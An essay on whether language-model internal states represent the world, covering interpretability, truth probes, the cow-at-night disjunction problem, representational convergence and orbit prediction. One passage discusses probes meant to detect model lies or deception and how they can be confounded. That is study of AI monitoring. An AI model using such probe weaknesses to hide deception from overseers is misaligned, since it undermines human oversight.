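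On their account, the states of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, may be less grounded than those of a chatbot that has never received a picture, because CLIP has no obvious function that concerns the world beyond its images. Attaching a robot arm to a finished language model makes no difference if the arm's successes and failures never affect the model. The post from 2026 mentions newer robot systems whose training does connect what the cameras record, what the robot does and whether it succeeds. These systems are a much better case for states that are about things in the world, because whether a robot that has learned to pick up a cup has the cup in its grip doesn't depend on what a rater believes.

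Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, objects that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device has grounded states, because they deny that grounding requires a mind. But neither of their two conditions concerns whether a state is separate from what reads it.

*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues instead that the speaker's intentions must determine which of an expression's many possible interpretations is correct, and that language models lack the attitudes this requires. But if intentions depend on internal states that are about things, we still have to explain how those states get their targets. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. A 2026 survey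 of the wider debate, co-written by Millière, traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. That seems true of this dispute, since few people disagree about how engineers train the models.

### An error or a mixed meaning?

Interpretability researchers face the target problem whenever they label a state. Wentworth and Petersen (2025), in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, use the example of the cow that looks like a horse at night. Suppose an image-denoising network has a vector for horses. When it receives a dim picture of a cow, the vector becomes active and the network fills in the details of a horse.

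Most methods label a vector by what it correlates with. By that standard, this vector is *polysemantic*, meaning it responds to several different things. But perhaps it has a single meaning and the network sometimes activates it by mistake. Correlation can't distinguish these two cases, which is the disjunction problem again. So a researcher who finds the network's true horse vector may discard it because it also responds to other things.

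Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at what training optimised the vector for. If training shaped it to be active exactly when there is a horse, then it represents horses, even though the shaping was imperfect. Wentworth adds that this may not be the right approach, but he offers it to show that the problem is not hopeless and that solving it takes more than correlations in a finished network.

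Commenters on the piece raised several difficulties for this suggestion:

- If none of someone's ancestors ever met a cow at night, selection never acted against mistaking one for a horse. The history may not favour "horse" over "horse or cow at night".
- Training acts on the network as a whole. A network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that each respond to a strange mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, as long as it combined them properly.
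- A later part of the network might catch the mistake, so an imperfect detector in one layer doesn't show that the network has the animal wrong.
- The researcher's method may have picked out a slightly wrong direction, in which case the error belongs to the measurement.

The second of these seems the most serious for artificial networks. We could identify the frog's system for catching prey and ask what it was for, but a direction among thousands of activations may have no function of its own.

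One commenter proposed a different test, judging a state by the predictions it leads to. Suppose someone sees a shape in a dark field and is about to turn on a flashlight. If her state leads her to expect brown fur or black and white patches with equal confidence, it may mean "horse or cow at night", and a cow doesn't make it wrong. If she confidently expects a horse and the light shows a cow, she was mistaken. Measured in bits, her error is 1 if she gave the cow a probability of 0.5 and about 6.6 if she gave it 0.01.

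This test doesn't depend on history, and it suits artificial networks well because an experimenter can activate the vector artificially and see whether the network then produces a horse's mane or something between a horse and a cow. The test is related to Pesonen's proposal that error is a mismatch between what a brain predicts and what it then observes.

A language model, however, predicts what comes next in a text. Suppose the text comes from a forum whose members think the earth is flat. A model that correctly predicts their next sentence has made no error by this test, even if the sentence is false. Petersen makes a similar point in the dialogue. When a model writes that the earth is flat, we judge it wrong by our own standard, as we do when we find a mistake in Wikipedia, but the model may be predicting well. The test can therefore distinguish an error from a mixed meaning, but it doesn't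 show that the state is about the earth rather than the forum.

### When truth and common belief agree

Whether states track the world or people's opinions matters most to researchers who hope to detect lies. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Burns and co-authors (2023) searched without labels for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, as they should if the direction represents truth.

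Suppose that a researcher tests a direction on 100 statements, and that the truth agrees with what most people believe on 90 of them. The other ten are common misconceptions or surprising facts. Two very different directions can get the same score:

| What the direction follows | Correct on the 90 | Correct on the other 10 | Score as a truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, with random errors on a tenth of the statements | 81 | 9 | 90% |
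| Common belief, without errors | 90 | 0 | 90% |

The total score doesn't show whether she has found a direction for truth or for common belief. The ten statements on which the two disagree do, because a truth direction should get nine of them right and a belief direction none. In practice she would want more than ten such statements, because a direction that was right about half the time on them would still get at least eight out of ten in about 5.5% of tests. The method that needs no labels can't distinguish truth from common belief either, because common belief also reverses with negation. For example, people who believe that horses sleep only standing up deny that they sleep lying down.

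Even a score of zero out of ten has two possible explanations. The direction may stand for "people believe this", or it may stand for "this is true" in a model that has learned ten misconceptions from its training data. As with the cow at night, a state with one meaning and ten errors can look exactly like a state with another meaning and no errors. To distinguish these, the researcher could add statements that mention belief explicitly, such as "Most people believe that horses sleep only standing up", which may be true even though the belief is false. She could also push the activations along the direction and ask the model whether horses ever lie down to sleep and what most people think about it. If only the answer about people's opinions changes, the direction probably isn't the one the model relies on for facts about horses.

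The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised the early probes in 2024. According to Williams and colleagues, they objected that the probes didn't work well on new kinds of statement, and that a state carrying information about truth isn't a belief unless the model uses it to guide what it does. In response, Marks and Tegmark (2024) built new sets of statements to test generalisation, and changed the model's activations to check whether this affected its answers. That answered much of the criticism about use, but an intervention still can't show which of two properties a state represents if the two go together in every statement tested.

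In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for calling a state in a language model a belief. The state should be accurate, be consistent with the model's other beliefs, and work the same way for different subjects, and the model should use it. They treat these as matters of degree, so a state can be more or less like a belief. In our example, a state that tracked common belief would be fairly accurate, which is a reason not to give high accuracy too much weight. Also in 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors tested linear probes as detectors of deception. Such probes need the same kind of control, because the examples of deception may share something else, such as a prompt that mentions money or punishment.

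### From a direction to a belief

Even a direction that tracked truth perfectly would not show what a model believes. To believe that Paris is the capital of France, a system has to represent the whole proposition and take a particular attitude to it. Other attitudes include supposing the proposition for the sake of argument and intending to make it true. David Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers should try to read such *propositional attitudes* from a network, which he calls *propositional interpretability*. Ideally, this would produce a running log of what the system believes, wants and intends.

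Williams and colleagues draw on Chalmers to point out that the term "features" covers several kinds of content: a state might represent an object, a property, or a complete fact. There is no settled account of whether, or how, a model builds representations of facts from representations of objects and properties. A lie detector would need that account, because a lie is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe. Detecting false statements isn't enough, since novelists and people who make honest mistakes also produce them.

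In Cummins's chess machine, whether a matrix counted as a belief about the position after a series of moves depended partly on the variable in which the program stored it. If attitudes in a language model work similarly, a researcher could read every representation correctly and still not know which ones the model was treating as fact. She would also have to find out what the later layers do with states in different places.

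An English sentence may not be able to express what a state represents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding a state from interpreting it. Researchers might locate a state, measure when it occurs and predict what happens when they change it, without having a concept for the distinction it draws. The paper presents this as a possibility to investigate, not as a finding. If such states exist, a log written in English would leave them out.

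### Do models converge on one world?

If a model trained on text and a model trained on pictures had internal states organised in the same way, it would be hard to believe that the text model's states were only about words. Huh and co-authors (2024) report something like this. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that as models become more capable, their internal states come to share a structure, whatever data they learned from, because the same reality lies behind all the data.

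To compare two models, the researchers give both the same set of items, or matching pictures and captions. For each model, they make a table of how similar its states are for every pair of items. Suppose one model stores a horse as (1, 0), a cow as (0.8, 0.6) and milk as (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.8 for the horse and the cow, 0.6 for the cow and milk, and 0 for the horse and milk. Another model might use (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Each item's vector is different in the two models, but the three similarities are the same. Huh and co-authors found that such tables agree more closely as models get larger and better.

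Gröger and co-authors (2026) reanalysed the comparison and found that some of the agreement comes from size alone. One possible reason is that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. The similarity between two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.5 in four dimensions and about 0.01 in 10,000. Two large networks with nothing in common could then produce similar tables, because in each table every item resembles itself and hardly anything else.

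After correcting for size, Gröger and co-authors found much weaker evidence that the models' overall structures converge. The models still placed the same items close together, and the paper calls this narrower claim the *Aristotelian* hypothesis. If a text model and a picture model both put horses next to donkeys, the text model has learned something from its training that isn't just a fact about spelling.

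In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that agreement of either kind doesn't determine what the states represent. The tables record similarities among states, and the same similarities could hold among horses, images of horses or descriptions of them. The tables also don't show which states are errors, since two models that both confuse cows with horses at night would agree perfectly. They think the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models that learn from large datasets develop similar useful structures. They recommend studying what particular states contribute to particular tasks, and which later parts of the model use them.

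The objection seems correct about the target, and it is also supported by the fact that people take the photographs as well as write the text. They photograph horses more often than the undersides of stones, and they usually photograph horses from the side. Two models could therefore converge on a structure that reflects what people find worth recording. Their agreement would be good evidence that both carry information about the world, but it would not settle whether their states are about horses or about what people record about horses.

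### Predicting orbits

Success at prediction is also a poor guide to which structure a model has learned. Vafa and co-authors (2025) trained a network on planetary orbits, and it learned to predict them well. But when they adapted it to related tasks, such as calculating the force on a planet, it didn't recover Newton's law of gravitation.

A simple case shows how this is possible. Imagine watching a circular orbit from the side, so that the planet seems to move back and forth along a line. If we note its position six times per orbit, we might get

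2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, 2, 1, …

Each number is the previous one minus the one before that. For example, −1 − 1 = −2, and −1 − (−2) = 1. The rule predicts every future position without using mass, distance from the star or force. Orbits with other periods need a different multiplier on the previous number, and elliptical ones need a more complicated rule, but a large network can learn many such rules.

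The experiment tests how much the network has learned about planets, which is a question about content, so it doesn't show that the network's states are only about sequences of numbers. A state could have a planet's position as its target and contain nothing about gravity. Astronomers predicted the positions of planets for centuries before Newton's theory of gravity, and those predictions were about the planets, not the astronomers' tables.
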